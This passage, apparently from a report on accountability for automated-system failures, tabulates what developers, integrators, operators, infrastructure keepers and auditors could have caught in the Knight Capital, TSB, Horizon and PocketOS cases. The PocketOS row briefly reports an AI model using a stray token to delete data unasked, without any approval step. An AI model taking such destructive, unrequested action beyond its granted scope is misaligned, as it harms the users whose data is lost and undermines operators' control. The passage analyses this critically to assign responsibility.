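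The operating firm is the strongest candidate for the main duty. It chooses how the system is used, benefits from that use and can stop it, and in each of the four cases below it could have caught something important. But it cannot show that the whole system is safe without help from others. TSB needed evidence from SABIS, and PocketOS needed Railway to explain what its tokens could do and where its backups were. The developer, the integrator and the keeper of the shared system should therefore each have to supply evidence about the parts they control.

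The operating firm's assurance that the whole system is safe is also not enough. The Post Office could have asked for audit data that might have cleared sub-postmasters, but it had reasons not to. A small shop may need only a hard limit on its agent and a review of its records, but a bank or state-owned company that can ruin people should have to let an independent auditor examine its evidence.

Three of the cases involved no AI model, so in those cases "developer" means whoever wrote the software. Some companies had more than one role. The entries rely on hindsight because they list what each party could have found if it had looked.

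| Case | Developer | Integrator | Operating firm | Keeper of the shared system | Auditor or supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Knight's programmers: the broken counter, by retesting the old function in 2005 | Knight's technicians: the missed server, by comparing all eight | Knight: the runaway orders, by linking its $2 million limit to an automatic stop | The exchanges: a sudden flood of orders, but not that Knight did not want them | The limit that was not connected to any control |
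| TSB | SABIS's suppliers: their own unfinished tests and tasks | SABIS: the misdirected requests, by testing both data centres together | TSB: the missing joint test, by asking what its staff had left out | SABIS again: the inconsistent setup of the two data centres it ran | The words "one data centre only" in the test report |
| Horizon | Fujitsu: the bugs described in its own fault reports | The Post Office and Fujitsu: mismatched lottery sales, by linking the two systems sooner | The Post Office: false shortfalls, by checking the audit data before blaming anyone | Fujitsu again: its staff's changes to branch records, by logging all of them | Errors in Horizon, given access to the audit data and fault reports |
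| PocketOS | Anthropic: the model's readiness to use a stray token and delete data unasked | Cursor: the deletion request, by holding it for approval | PocketOS: the stray token, and the lack of a recent backup it could reach | Railway: the old endpoint with no delay, and tokens with more power than customers needed | The missing backup, by asking PocketOS to restore one |
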